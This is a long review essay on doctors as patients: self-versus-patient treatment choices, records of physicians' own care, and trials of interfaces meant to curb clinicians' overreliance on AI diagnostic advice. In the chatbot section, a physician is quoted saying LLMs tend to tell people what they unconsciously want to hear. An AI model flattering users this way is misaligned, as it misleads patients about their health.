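A physician choosing for herself can follow her own preferences, but when she advises a patient she may consider what most patients want or what her colleagues would approve of. Doctors also disagree about what they would want for themselves. Lind, DelVecchio Good and colleagues (1991), in *Oncologists vary in their willingness to undertake anti-cancer therapies*, asked 51 cancer specialists whether they would accept chemotherapy or radiotherapy for various common cancers. At least 85% of the specialists gave the same answer in only 37% of the 30 cases involving standard treatments. Surgeons may also have a practical reason to treat their own hands differently, since a surgeon with a broken wrist has to consider when he can operate again.

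Ubel favours an emotional explanation. In Medical Xpress' *Doctors recommend different treatments for patients than for themselves* (2011), he argues that physicians can set their feelings aside when they advise a patient, but those feelings "may loom large" when they choose for themselves. A physician who imagines her own legs paralysed may dread it more than a 4% chance warrants. This explanation fits both of his vignettes, but the choices alone can't confirm it, because a physician who calmly preferred death to paralysis would give the same answer.

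Another possible reason is that a doctor whose patient dies may have to answer to the family or a court. When asked for their reasons, 93% of the Spanish GPs mentioned fear of legal consequences. Gupta (2011), in *What Would You Do, Doc?*, similarly suggests that Ubel's physicians may have been more candid when choosing for themselves because they didn't have to explain the decision to anyone. But this explanation fits the flu vignette poorly. Doctors afraid of blame would have good reason to avoid an experimental drug that kills one patient in 100 and paralyses four, yet physicians recommended it more often than they chose it for themselves.

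The last explanation is distance from the outcome. Batteux and colleagues describe theories in which people think more abstractly about someone else's problem and concentrate on its most important feature. In Ubel's vignettes, that feature is presumably survival. If distance is the cause, the gap should be smaller when people decide for someone close to them. The pooled medical studies don't show this. The estimated gap was 0.26 of a standard deviation for friends, relatives and others close to the decider, and 0.32 for strangers, but the figure for strangers came from only four results and could easily have been zero. Batteux and colleagues conclude that people are more cautious on behalf of those close to them, but these two estimates don't support that either.

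### Whether either choice is a mistake

Doctors who choose differently for themselves than for their patients aren't necessarily wrong in either case. A doctor who would rather die than live with paralysis is consistent in refusing the flu treatment, and she gives good advice if she then recommends it to a patient who feels differently.

Ubel's vignettes allow a stricter test because the two options in each differ mainly in one respect: four in 100 patients who would die under one option would survive with a complication under the other. (The flu treatment also has the advantage of halving hospital stays.) Choosing the option with more deaths therefore makes sense only for someone who thinks the complications are, on average, worse than death.

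*Patients, doctors and risk attitudes* (2023) describes a growing consensus that both cautious and risk-seeking choices can be rational. A taste for risk can justify a gamble that offers a chance of something better in return for a chance of something worse. But if a person prefers the complications to death, it can't justify choosing the option with more deaths, because that option offers no chance of anything better.

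According to InSight+ (2011), more than 90% of people in earlier research rated the complications of the colon operation as better than death. If physicians feel the same way, fewer than 10% should have picked the operation with more deaths, but 37.8% chose it for themselves and 24.5% recommended it to patients. By this standard, physicians made the same mistake when giving advice, but less often. The standard is harder to apply to paralysis, which more people might sincerely consider worse than death. Ubel and his co-authors call the best choice in both vignettes "debatable".

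In an editorial published with the study and quoted by Healio, Eric Shaban and colleagues, who work in palliative care, give a reason to trust the personal choices more. They suggest that physicians can readily imagine a patient adapting to a disability, but grasp how much suffering it might bring only when they picture it happening to themselves. If they are right, physicians' recommendations to patients don't fully account for that suffering. Their disagreement with Ubel depends on whether a healthy person's dread of a disability accurately predicts what living with it is like, which the vignettes can't show.

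### Choosing a treatment is not making a diagnosis

These experiments are weak evidence about whether doctors misdiagnose themselves. Ubel's vignettes name the disease and state the chance of each outcome, so physicians have no X-ray to misread or symptom to explain away. They also only imagine having cancer, so they have no real illness to deny. Choosing a treatment differs from making a diagnosis, too, because the right treatment can depend on what the patient values, while whether the radiologist had pneumonia or heart failure did not depend on what he wanted.

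One survey compares how health workers diagnose flu in themselves and in their patients, though without random assignment. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Discrepancy Between Influenza Vaccine Recommendation and Uptake Among Healthcare Workers*, surveyed 390 doctors, nurses and technicians in four Chinese provinces. Of those who had caught flu in the previous year, about half had diagnosed themselves from experience, and 27% had tested positive at a hospital. Yet 97.8% of the doctors said they would order a test for a patient with suspected flu.

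The two figures describe different people in different situations, so the difference between them may not be a double standard. Many of those who diagnosed themselves were not doctors, and patients who come to a hospital are probably sicker than a nurse who recognises a mild case at home. The survey also didn't check whether the self-diagnoses were correct.

It also found that 93.6% of the health workers recommended the flu vaccine to patients, but only 22.3% had it every year. Inconvenience was the most common difficulty, and over half of those who had never had the vaccine said they forgot. None of the four provinces offered it free to health workers. A doctor can sincerely recommend the vaccine and still not get round to having it, because having it takes time and money that recommending it does not.

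### When the patient asks a chatbot

A web search found no study of physicians using AI advice about their own symptoms. The closest match is an anecdote, *I Invented a Headache to Test AI. Here’s What I Found*, in which Dubois, a physician who wasn't ill, describes asking ChatGPT about two made-up complaints, hand pain and a severe headache. The replies included no questions about his age or how the symptoms had started, although the hand pain had supposedly followed a blow from a sledgehammer. One reply suggested lying down in a dark room, even though the headache could have been caused by bleeding in the brain. The answers improved once he supplied the details. Unlike Dubois, a doctor who is really ill may not know which details are missing.

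The best controlled evidence comes from a *Nature Medicine* study of laypeople by Bean and colleagues, which Wachter cited in the dispute over autonomous AI. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls it the largest user study of LLMs for helping the public with medical decisions. About 1,300 people took part. Doctors helped write ten scenarios, which The Express Tribune (2026) describes as ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain bleed. Some participants consulted one of three LLMs about their assigned scenario, and others used any source they liked, usually a search engine.

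When the researchers typed in the full scenarios themselves, the LLMs gave the correct diagnosis 94% of the time, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Participants who used the same LLMs identified the problem only about 35% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those who used search engines. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the difference between the two groups was statistically meaningful.

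Much of the loss seems to have come from what people typed. One participant told an LLM about severe stomach pains lasting an hour, but left out where the pain was and how often it came. The LLM suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and Dubois reports that the first message was incomplete in 16 of them. The LLMs also sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information (Nature Asia, 2026). Thirty conversations are too few for a precise estimate, and an incomplete first message isn't always the reason for a wrong answer.

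The LLMs also dated from late 2024, and one that asked more questions might have obtained some of the missing facts. Dubois got ChatGPT to ask more questions by telling it to request all the information it needed from him before answering.

These results don't apply directly to physicians. A physician knows that the site and timing of a pain matter, so she would probably describe the symptoms of gallstones better than the lay participants did. She should also be better at noticing when an answer makes no sense.

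A doctor who describes her own illness to an LLM may leave out different facts than the participants in Bean's study did. If the hepatitis researcher had typed "Raynaud's phenomenon" into an LLM, or the radiologist had assured it that he had no heart symptoms, it would have received a neat medical history with the most important clue missing or explained away. Bean's participants were describing somebody else's symptoms, so they had no theory about their own illness to defend.

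An LLM may also give a physician's theory too much weight. Dubois describes a test of ChatGPT Health in which the advice was less urgent when a vignette included a relative's opinion, such as a husband's guess that the problem was a muscle strain. In Harvard Gazette's *Should you ask ChatGPT for medical advice?*, Adam Rodman, a physician who questioned what Qazi's trial had shown, says that LLMs, like search engines, tend to give people what they unconsciously want to hear. A confident diagnosis in correct medical language might influence an LLM more than a husband's guess, but nobody seems to have tested this with doctors describing their own illnesses.

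Researchers could test whether doctors respond differently to AI advice about themselves by combining Ubel's design with the experiments on wrong advice. Physicians would read a description of symptoms, half of them imagining the symptoms as their own, and write down a diagnosis. An LLM would then give correct advice to some physicians in each group and wrong advice to the others. If those imagining themselves as the patient had a higher harmful switching rate, that would mean the role makes automation bias worse, while a lower helpful switching rate would mean it makes them reject more good advice. The experiment would still leave out real fear. To include it, researchers would have to recruit doctors who had just noticed a symptom of their own and record what they typed into an LLM.

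## What medical records show about doctors as patients

Medical records cover doctors who were actually ill, whereas vignette studies rely on healthy doctors imagining illness. Records can show which tests and drugs a doctor received, how far a cancer had spread by the time of diagnosis, and how long the doctor lived. They rarely show the reasoning behind decisions about care. The chart of the radiologist who misread his own X-ray would list pneumonia, antibiotics and a late troponin test, but a researcher with thousands of such charts couldn't tell that the patient had diagnosed himself.

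Doctors are also hard to compare fairly with other patients, because they earn more than most people, have less free time and may be healthier. A doctor who gets fewer tests may need fewer. Some of the studies below account for these differences much better than others. The records in all of the studies end before LLMs came into use, so they can't show what happens when a sick doctor consults one.

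### Do doctors get the care that guidelines recommend?

In *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2019) studied physicians as patients to find an upper limit on how much better information could improve patients' care. They reasoned that if even physicians get poor care, leaflets and websites can't be expected to do much for everyone else. The US military's health system uses the same identification numbers for patients and for the people who treat them, so the researchers could identify nearly 35,000 military physicians in records from 2003 to 2013.

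The study covered both low-value care, which guidelines advise against or consider overused, and high-value care, which guidelines recommend for nearly everyone with a given condition. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of medical knowledge from other reasons physicians might get less care. Physicians who used their knowledge should get less low-value care and more high-value care, while physicians who disliked treatment, or were healthier in ways the records missed, would get less of both.

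Frakes and colleagues mainly compared military physicians with other officers, because their pay and working hours are similar. They also compared the two groups' dependents, such as spouses and children, who should resemble each other even more closely. The physicians' dependents have an expert to ask at home. Everyone had the same insurance plan, which charged active-duty members and their families nothing for visits or tests.

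The table gives some of the results for the physicians themselves. Its last column shows the physicians' improvement divided by the gap between the baseline rate and the ideal rate.

| Care | Baseline rate | Ideal rate | Difference for physicians, in points | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 31.0% | 15% | −1.7 | 11% |
| Chest X-ray before low-risk surgery | 9.6% | 0% | −2.2 | 22% |
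| Any needless test before low-risk surgery | 35.1% | 0% | −0.5 | 2% |
| Full set of yearly diabetes checks | 57.8% | 100% | +0.6 | 1% |
| Statins for at least 80% of the year, in heart disease | 46.7% | 100% | −1.7 | None |
| Days covered by blood pressure drugs in first year | 72.3% | 100% | +1.9 | 7% |

Only the differences for chest X-rays and blood pressure drugs are statistically significant. Frakes and colleagues conclude that for most kinds of low-value care, physicians as patients are less than a fifth of the way from ordinary care to what the guidelines recommend. Chest X-rays are a slight exception, perhaps because they expose the patient to a little radiation. A needless blood test does almost no harm, so even a physician who knows it is needless may not bother to refuse it.

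Some of these estimates are rough. For the diabetes checks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between physicians and other officers runs from 3.8 percentage points worse to 5.0 better. Even at the top of that range, more than a third of physicians with diabetes would miss part of their recommended care. Physicians' children were only slightly more likely to have had several of the recommended vaccines, and physicians' dependents had only somewhat fewer needless tests before surgery.

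As patients, doctors in Sweden followed medication guidelines less often than other people. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) used prescription records for the whole population to measure how often patients followed 63 of these guidelines. Some recommend a drug, such as a statin after a heart attack, and others advise against one, such as certain sleeping pills in old age. The researchers compared doctors and their partners, parents and children with other people of similar age, income and education.

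People without a doctor in the close family followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time. The rate for doctors and their close relatives was 3.8 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 4.1). The gap was 8.4 points for doctors themselves and 1.8 points for their relatives alone. Adherence was lower among doctors and their families for 41 of the 63 guidelines, significantly so for 20. It was significantly higher for three.

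Wealth doesn't explain why doctors and their families followed guidelines less, because Swedes with access to other well-paid professions tended to follow them more. A preference for taking drugs doesn't explain it either, because doctors and their families fell short by about the same amount on guidelines to take a drug (2.9 points) as on guidelines to avoid one (3.4 points).

The records don't show who wrote each prescription or include unfilled prescriptions. A doctor who took a drug against the guidelines may have persuaded a colleague to prescribe it or prescribed it himself. Self-prescribing is common among doctors in the surveys described earlier. It could be one reason the gap is so much larger for doctors than for their relatives, but Finkelstein and colleagues couldn't test this.

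### Births and advanced cancer

The case for medical knowledge looks stronger in childbirth. Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, linked Californian birth records from 1996 to 2005 to the state's register of doctors and identified 3,286 physicians who had their first baby. They compared these women with other mothers in families where at least one parent had a college degree.

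In hospitals not owned by a health insurer, 29.1% of mothers who were not physicians had a caesarean. After adjustment for age, medical risks and similar factors, the physicians' rate was 2.14 percentage points (about 7%) lower. The paper's summary rounds its various estimates to about 10%. Physicians had just as many planned caesareans but 11% fewer unscheduled ones, in which the obstetrician recommends surgery after the mother goes into labour.

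This pattern makes a general dislike of surgery a less likely explanation, since physicians who wanted to avoid surgery altogether would presumably have fewer planned caesareans too. The pattern also fits the medical guidelines, which are fairly clear about when to plan a caesarean but often vague about when to give up on a slow labour. An informed patient therefore has more room to influence the decision during labour.

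Johnson and Rehavi think money is part of the explanation. Obstetricians usually earn more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth, but in the insurer-owned hospitals most doctors were on a salary and the insurer bore the extra cost. Mothers who weren't physicians had fewer caesareans in those hospitals than in others, while physicians had about the same adjusted rate in both. Physicians and their babies also had fewer complications, so there is no sign that avoiding surgery harmed their health.

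Frakes and colleagues found similar reductions in caesareans among military births but judged them differently. Meeting the World Health Organization's recommended rate would require cutting American caesareans by more than half, and the reduction among physicians, who are about as well informed as patients can be, is only a small part of that. The two papers also reach different conclusions about the effect of how doctors are paid. Military doctors on bases receive a salary, while civilian doctors off base are more often paid for each service, yet the difference between physicians and other patients was not consistently larger off base.

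In another paper called *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a larger advantage among Taiwanese patients with advanced cancer. They had hospital records for 611 physician-patients and 279,399 others, but a simple comparison would have meant little because the physicians were older, richer and mostly men, and they picked more experienced doctors.

The researchers therefore matched patients by sex, age, income, cancer site and earlier hospital spending, first within the same hospital and then within the same hospital and attending doctor. The stricter match rules out the possibility that physician-patients did better only because they chose better doctors, but it also excludes about 95% of them.

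| | Same hospital | Same hospital and doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Physician-patients | 98 | 31 |
| Other patients | 565 | 69 |
| Had surgery | +0.7 points | −8.3 points |
| Had radiation therapy | +1.6 | −7.1 |
| Had targeted drugs | +10.9 | +16.7 |
| Alive after 180 days | +0.8 | +2.5 |
| Alive after one year | +4.5 | +9.3 |
| Alive after three years | +13.4 | +7.1 |

In both comparisons, physician-patients got more targeted drugs, which attack particular features of a tumour's cells, and lived longer. They had less surgery and radiation only in the stricter comparison. Nine percentage points of 31 people is about three people, and a few patients can affect the result even more than that suggests, because the analysis counts hospital admissions and so gives more weight to patients who were admitted often.

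Another problem is that the matching used the site of the cancer but not its cell type, and many targeted drugs work only against tumours with a particular mutation. If more of the 31 physicians happened to have such tumours, they would have received more of these drugs and might have lived longer without making better decisions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their matched sample is small and that matching may not remove every bias.

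### Healthier hearts

Doctors also have less heart disease than other people. Ko, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Cardiovascular Risk Factors and Outcomes Among Practicing Physicians*, followed 17,071 physicians and 5.3 million other residents of Ontario from 2008 to 2015. All were aged 40 to 75 at the start, and none had been hospitalized for a heart attack, stroke or heart failure. After adjustment, physicians had a 22% lower risk of a combined outcome that included cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke (hazard ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.85).

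They achieved this with less preventive care. About 76% of physicians had a cholesterol test during the eight years, compared with 84% of other people. Physicians also saw a primary care doctor less often, 1.7 times a year instead of 4.0, but saw specialists more often. Ko and colleagues suggest that many physicians consult specialists directly at work and handle routine matters themselves. A conversation with a cardiologist in the corridor would not appear in the records, so physicians may have had more care than the figures show.

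Not all of this should be credited to good medical decisions, because physicians began the study with much less high blood pressure and diabetes, and they smoked less. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but they had survey data on smoking for only 1.8% of the people in the study, including 185 physicians, and estimated the rest statistically. They measured income by neighbourhood. A comparison with lawyers or engineers would have been more informative than one with the whole province.

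One detail does fit the idea that physicians act sooner. Their risk of a heart attack was 32% lower, but they had procedures to open or bypass blocked heart arteries almost as often as other people (hazard ratio 0.94, 0.86 to 1.04). Treating narrowed arteries before they cause a heart attack would produce this pattern, but so would easy access to cardiologists who favor these procedures. Dennis Ko said in TCTMD's *Physicians as Patients* that physicians may be more attuned to certain symptoms, but that it is "difficult to know" what the findings mean.

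*Acute Myocardial Infarction* compared 28,062 physicians in Taiwan with 84,186 other people of the same age and sex. Between 2007 and 2012, 0.37% of the physicians and 0.49% of the others had a heart attack. The odds ratio was 0.76 before adjustment and 0.57 (0.46 to 0.72) after adjustment for diabetes, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and region.

The adjusted figure may understate the physicians' relative risk of heart attack. Unlike the Ontario physicians, these physicians had more recorded high blood pressure and high cholesterol than the comparison group, so the adjustment raises the number of heart attacks expected among them. If they had more diagnoses only because they got mild cases diagnosed sooner, their risk was never that high, and the unadjusted figure is closer to the truth.

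### Do doctors find their own cancers late?

Stage at diagnosis is the most direct evidence in these records of whether doctors misjudge their own symptoms. Doctors should be diagnosed at a later stage if they are in denial and at an earlier stage if they recognise the warning signs.

*A comparison of the stages at which cancer is diagnosed in physicians* (Hsu, Kung and colleagues, 2015) covers the six most common cancers in Taiwan from 1999 to 2012. The study matched 536 physicians, including dentists and practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine, with 2,680 other patients by age, sex, income and place of residence. The two groups were diagnosed at almost the same stages. At diagnosis, 22.2% of the physicians and 20.4% of the others had stage IV cancer, the most advanced, while 8.8% and 8.7% were at stage 0, the earliest. Chen and colleagues likewise found no sign that Taiwanese physicians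 were diagnosed with cancer earlier.

So on average, medical training neither sped up diagnosis nor delayed it. Both effects could still have occurred and cancelled out, if some doctors caught their cancers early and a similar number explained away their symptoms. Stage also depends on how fast a tumour grows and whether it causes symptoms, which medical knowledge can't change.

Breast and cervical cancer were the exception. Among women with either disease, physicians had 2.64 times the odds of a stage IV diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 5.81). After adjustment, the odds ratio was 2.37 (1.01 to 5.57). When Hsu and colleagues excluded the dentists and traditional practitioners, it was 2.46, but the interval of 0.92 to 6.58 includes 1, which means no difference.

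These numbers come from very few women. Only 16 of the study's 142 female physicians had stage IV cancer of any type studied, and the number with stage IV breast or cervical cancer may be well below that. Of the 24 adjusted comparisons Hsu and colleagues reported, this was the only one to reach statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.048. When there is no real difference, about one comparison in 20 will reach significance by chance.

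Hsu and colleagues suspect that female physicians skip screening, and they cite a survey in which only 12% of female medical staff had mammograms as recommended. This is plausible, but they had no data on whether the women in their own study had been screened. If skipped screening were the cause, we would also expect fewer of the physicians to have very early (stage 0) cancers, which screening is good at finding. But across all the cancers studied, 24.6% of the female physicians were at stage 0, compared with 23.0% of the other women. The stage IV result is therefore weak evidence that female physicians neglect their own health, though it is a reason to repeat the study in a larger country.

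### Three explanations for the mixed results

One explanation is that medical knowledge makes little difference to a patient's care. The military results support this, but the 8.4-point gap in the Swedish results suggests that being a doctor changes what people do about their medication, even if it moves them away from the guidelines.

Expertise in the relevant specialty may matter too. Among the physician mothers whose specialties Johnson and Rehavi knew, those with the most relevant expertise had lower caesarean rates than the others. In Taiwan, physicians with no expertise in their own cancer and no professional tie to the attending doctor got different treatment from other patients but lived no longer, although that comparison was also very small. Frakes and colleagues pooled all specialties, so their study tests general medical training better than it tests expertise. A military surgeon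 with diabetes, for example, may not remember how often he needs his eyes checked. They tried to analyse obstetricians separately, but had only 116 births among obstetricians' dependents.

Another explanation is that the treating doctor decides, whoever the patient is. Frakes and colleagues lean towards this and suggest that even well-informed patients mostly defer to their doctors. This would explain the tests before surgery, which a clinic may order routinely for every surgical patient. A physician awaiting a hernia repair would have to object to a blood test that costs him nothing, and few people want to argue with their surgeon.

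If treating doctors decide what care physician-patients receive, physician-patients should differ most from other patients where they can act alone. The Swedish results fit this prediction if doctors there often prescribe for themselves. The American drug results fit it poorly, because patients decide each day whether to take a prescribed statin, and military physicians with heart disease were no better at taking theirs than other officers.

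A treating doctor may also decide differently because the patient is a colleague. In Johnson and Rehavi's model, the obstetrician recommends fewer unnecessary caesareans to mothers she thinks might see through the advice, without waiting for them to object. Only about a fifth of the difference in caesarean rates came from physician-mothers' choice of hospital or doctor, and in the military data they chose doctors with higher caesarean rates than other mothers did. The care itself therefore differed, but a birth record can't show whether the patient spoke up or the obstetrician was being careful around another doctor.

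The remaining possibility is that physicians depart from guidelines for good reasons. Guidelines are for the typical patient, and a doctor may know why she isn't typical. If so, doctors should depart most where the evidence behind a guideline is weakest. Finkelstein and colleagues found this pattern for drugs in pregnancy. Women with a doctor in the close family followed the guidelines less than other women did, by 2.3 points for drugs to be used only when clearly needed and by 1.2 points for drugs with a stricter warning against any use. For other guidelines, the gap was 3.7 points where the evidence was weaker and 3.4 where it was stronger, a difference too small to tell from chance.

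The largest gap, 5.2 points, was for antibiotics. Under these guidelines, patients should start with a drug that kills fewer kinds of bacteria, mainly to slow the spread of resistance. A doctor who gives her child a broader antibiotic may be helping the child while adding to resistance that harms everyone else. That is a reason to depart from the guidelines, but it isn't what people usually mean by good clinical judgement.

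Good reasons can't fully explain why doctors and their families departed from guidelines, because they also departed from ones with strong evidence behind them. A doctor's personal choice isn't automatically wise, and the physicians in Ubel's study often chose the option with more deaths for themselves. Finkelstein and colleagues cite research in which patients did worse when their doctors departed from prescribing guidelines, and other research in which Swedes with a health professional in the family were healthier overall. Their own study didn't track what happened to patients who departed from guidelines. To find out whether such departures were justified, researchers would have to compare the later health of doctors who followed a guideline with that of similar doctors who didn't, and learn from clinical notes or interviews why each of them made that choice.

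## Interface designs that prompt clinicians to check advice

Doctors can be right or wrong to reject an AI's advice, and researchers have tried to improve that decision by changing what appears on the screen. A good design would lead clinicians to reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, and would take little of their time. Nobody seems to have tested such designs on doctors assessing their own symptoms, so the evidence below concerns other people's illnesses or isn't medical.

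### A traffic light beside the advice

In their first trial, Qazi and colleagues found that physicians offered flawed ChatGPT advice scored much lower than those offered sound advice. They then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. In this trial, 72 physicians with training in LLMs diagnosed six vignettes. All could open written recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

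Physicians in the control group saw only the recommendation. The others also saw a "nudge" with two parts. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, shown at the top of the panel to remind them that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The second was a rating of the recommendation for that case, shown as a red, orange or green light.

According to the trial's registration, the rating was the average of confidence figures from three LLMs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange if it was anything in between. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 60% would average about 82% and produce a red light. GPT-5.1 also generated the advice, so only two of the three raters were different models.

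Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). As in the first trial, that figure averages the vignettes with flawed advice and those with sound advice. The gain on the vignettes with flawed advice would be about 15 points if the nudge had no effect on the rest, and larger if it also made physicians doubt sound advice.

Qazi and colleagues describe the light as a cue for selective attention, which makes the physician look harder at doubtful cases. But the light is also a second opinion from other models, so it gives her diagnostic information. Suppose it turns red for 80% of flawed recommendations and 10% of sound ones. When half of all recommendations are flawed, as in the trial, a red light raises the chance that the advice is wrong from 50% to 89%. A physician could improve her score by distrusting anything under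 a red light, without examining the case more closely. A third group that saw the same reminder to check on every case would have helped separate these two effects. That reminder gives no clue about which advice is wrong, so any gain in that group would have to come from closer checking.

If the benefit comes mainly from information, it depends on how well the three models detect errors, and the trial probably made the errors easy to detect. The researchers had planted them, so GPT-5.1 was rating advice that it might never have given. In a hospital, the wrong advice would be GPT-5.1's own mistake, which it is more likely to approve, and the other two models might make the same mistake.

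Suppose each of the three models gives full confidence to 20% of wrong recommendations. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be fully confident in 0.8% of wrong recommendations (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always err together, the figure is 20%. When that happens, the physician sees a green light beside wrong advice, and she is worse off than with no light if it persuades her not to check. The platform kept its standard safety warnings on screen even with a green light, but general warnings did little for the medical students in Kıyak's trial.

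### What a confidence figure can do

A simpler design shows the program's confidence in each answer. These confidence figures are calibrated if they match how often the program is right, so that about 90 of every 100 answers marked 90% are correct.

Suppose a doctor working alone gets 75 of 100 cases right and a program gets 78. The program shows 90% confidence in 60 of the cases and 60% in the other 40, and both figures are accurate, so it gets 54 and 24 right. If the doctor is equally accurate in both groups, she should use the program's answer in the first and her own in the second. She then gets 84 right (54 + 30), more than either would alone.

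The same strategy fails if the displayed confidence is unrelated to accuracy. If the program is right 78% of the time in both groups, she gets about 77 cases right, slightly fewer than by copying it every time. Calibration alone isn't enough either, because a program that displayed 78% beside every answer would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help her decide which answers to check. Qazi's traffic light also depends on calibration, because it compares the models' stated confidence with a measured accuracy. If the models usually give 95%, few wrong recommendations will turn the light red.

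*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found only two experiments that tested confidence displays on clinicians. In one, showing the AI's certainty improved diagnostic performance, but clinicians did worse when the displayed certainty was high, which may reflect automation bias. In the other, an explanation helped experts when the AI's certainty was low, but it didn't help non-experts.

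The review also cites a study in which clinicians trusted an AI more after seeing its performance figures. Qazi and colleagues showed doctors ChatGPT's accuracy to make them trust it less. A doctor who sees a figure of 90% may become more cautious because a tenth of the advice is wrong, or may be reassured that nearly all of it is right. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so its results can't separate their effects.

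The wording of the advice may matter too. In another study from the review, people agreed with an AI more often when its advice was worded as an instruction than when it was worded as a neutral description. A program that reports "fluid in both lungs" might therefore leave more of the judgement to the doctor than one that advises treating heart failure. But more agreement is harmful only when the advice is wrong, so this result alone doesn't show which wording is better.

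### Explanations as a safeguard

If a program shows why it reached a diagnosis, a clinician should be able to spot bad reasoning and reject the conclusion. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea with deliberately biased programs. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

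The ordinary program with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with their accuracy without AI, while the biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not significantly reduce this harm, even though they showed that a biased program was relying on irrelevant features. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80, which is a clue to a patient's age but can't show whether the patient has pneumonia.

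One reason may be that this kind of explanation doesn't save the clinician any work. To judge whether a highlighted area matters, she has to interpret the X-ray herself, which is the task she wanted help with. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that across five experiments with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An explanation that cites a blood test result meets that condition, because she can look up the result in seconds.

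Explanations may also add little when the AI is useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a map of the image areas behind the prediction. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

LLMs can generate explanations in sentences, which are easier to read than a coloured map but not always easier to check. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which LLM explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that explanations lead people to overestimate an LLM's accuracy.

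Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases with no LLM or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The errors in the output were made by GPT-4, not inserted by the researchers.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no LLM | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong |
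|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct, and only the gain of 12.2 points was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct an LLM's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. They followed right advice more often with the reasoning, and GPT-4 was right more often when its instructions asked for reasoning.

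To control for that second advantage, the researchers looked only at cases where all three outputs were correct or all three were wrong. Accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 77.6% with no LLM, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. A separate analysis of all the cases, which adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, still favoured the reasoning, so its benefit as a safeguard remains uncertain.

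The result for the list of five is more surprising, since doctors learn to list alternatives to avoid anchoring. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diseases make the list look complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. But some of these radiologists might have made the same mistakes without the advice, and the two formats were also compared on different cases. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list, and its diagnosis was wrong in four with the reasoning. Some of the seven may have been hard for everyone.

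Citations, like other explanations, make physicians more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice. In the CORA experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had been wrong accepted CORA's correct answer 77% of the time when they judged that a citation supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. This trust was partly justified, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the rest. But physicians who had been right usually switched to CORA's wrong answer when they judged that a citation supported it.

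### Making the user think first

Cognitive forcing designs make users think before they can see or accept advice. Doctors already use versions of this without AI, such as a checklist or a pause before they settle on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*, a study in which 199 members of the public did a task about food.

Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient in 75% of the pictures. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. The forcing designs made others wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to request it, or answer first and then revise. Another group had no AI.

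When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately followed it in 64% of cases, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. They picked the correct ingredient 8% of the time with immediate advice, 27% with forcing and 49% with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost with immediate advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

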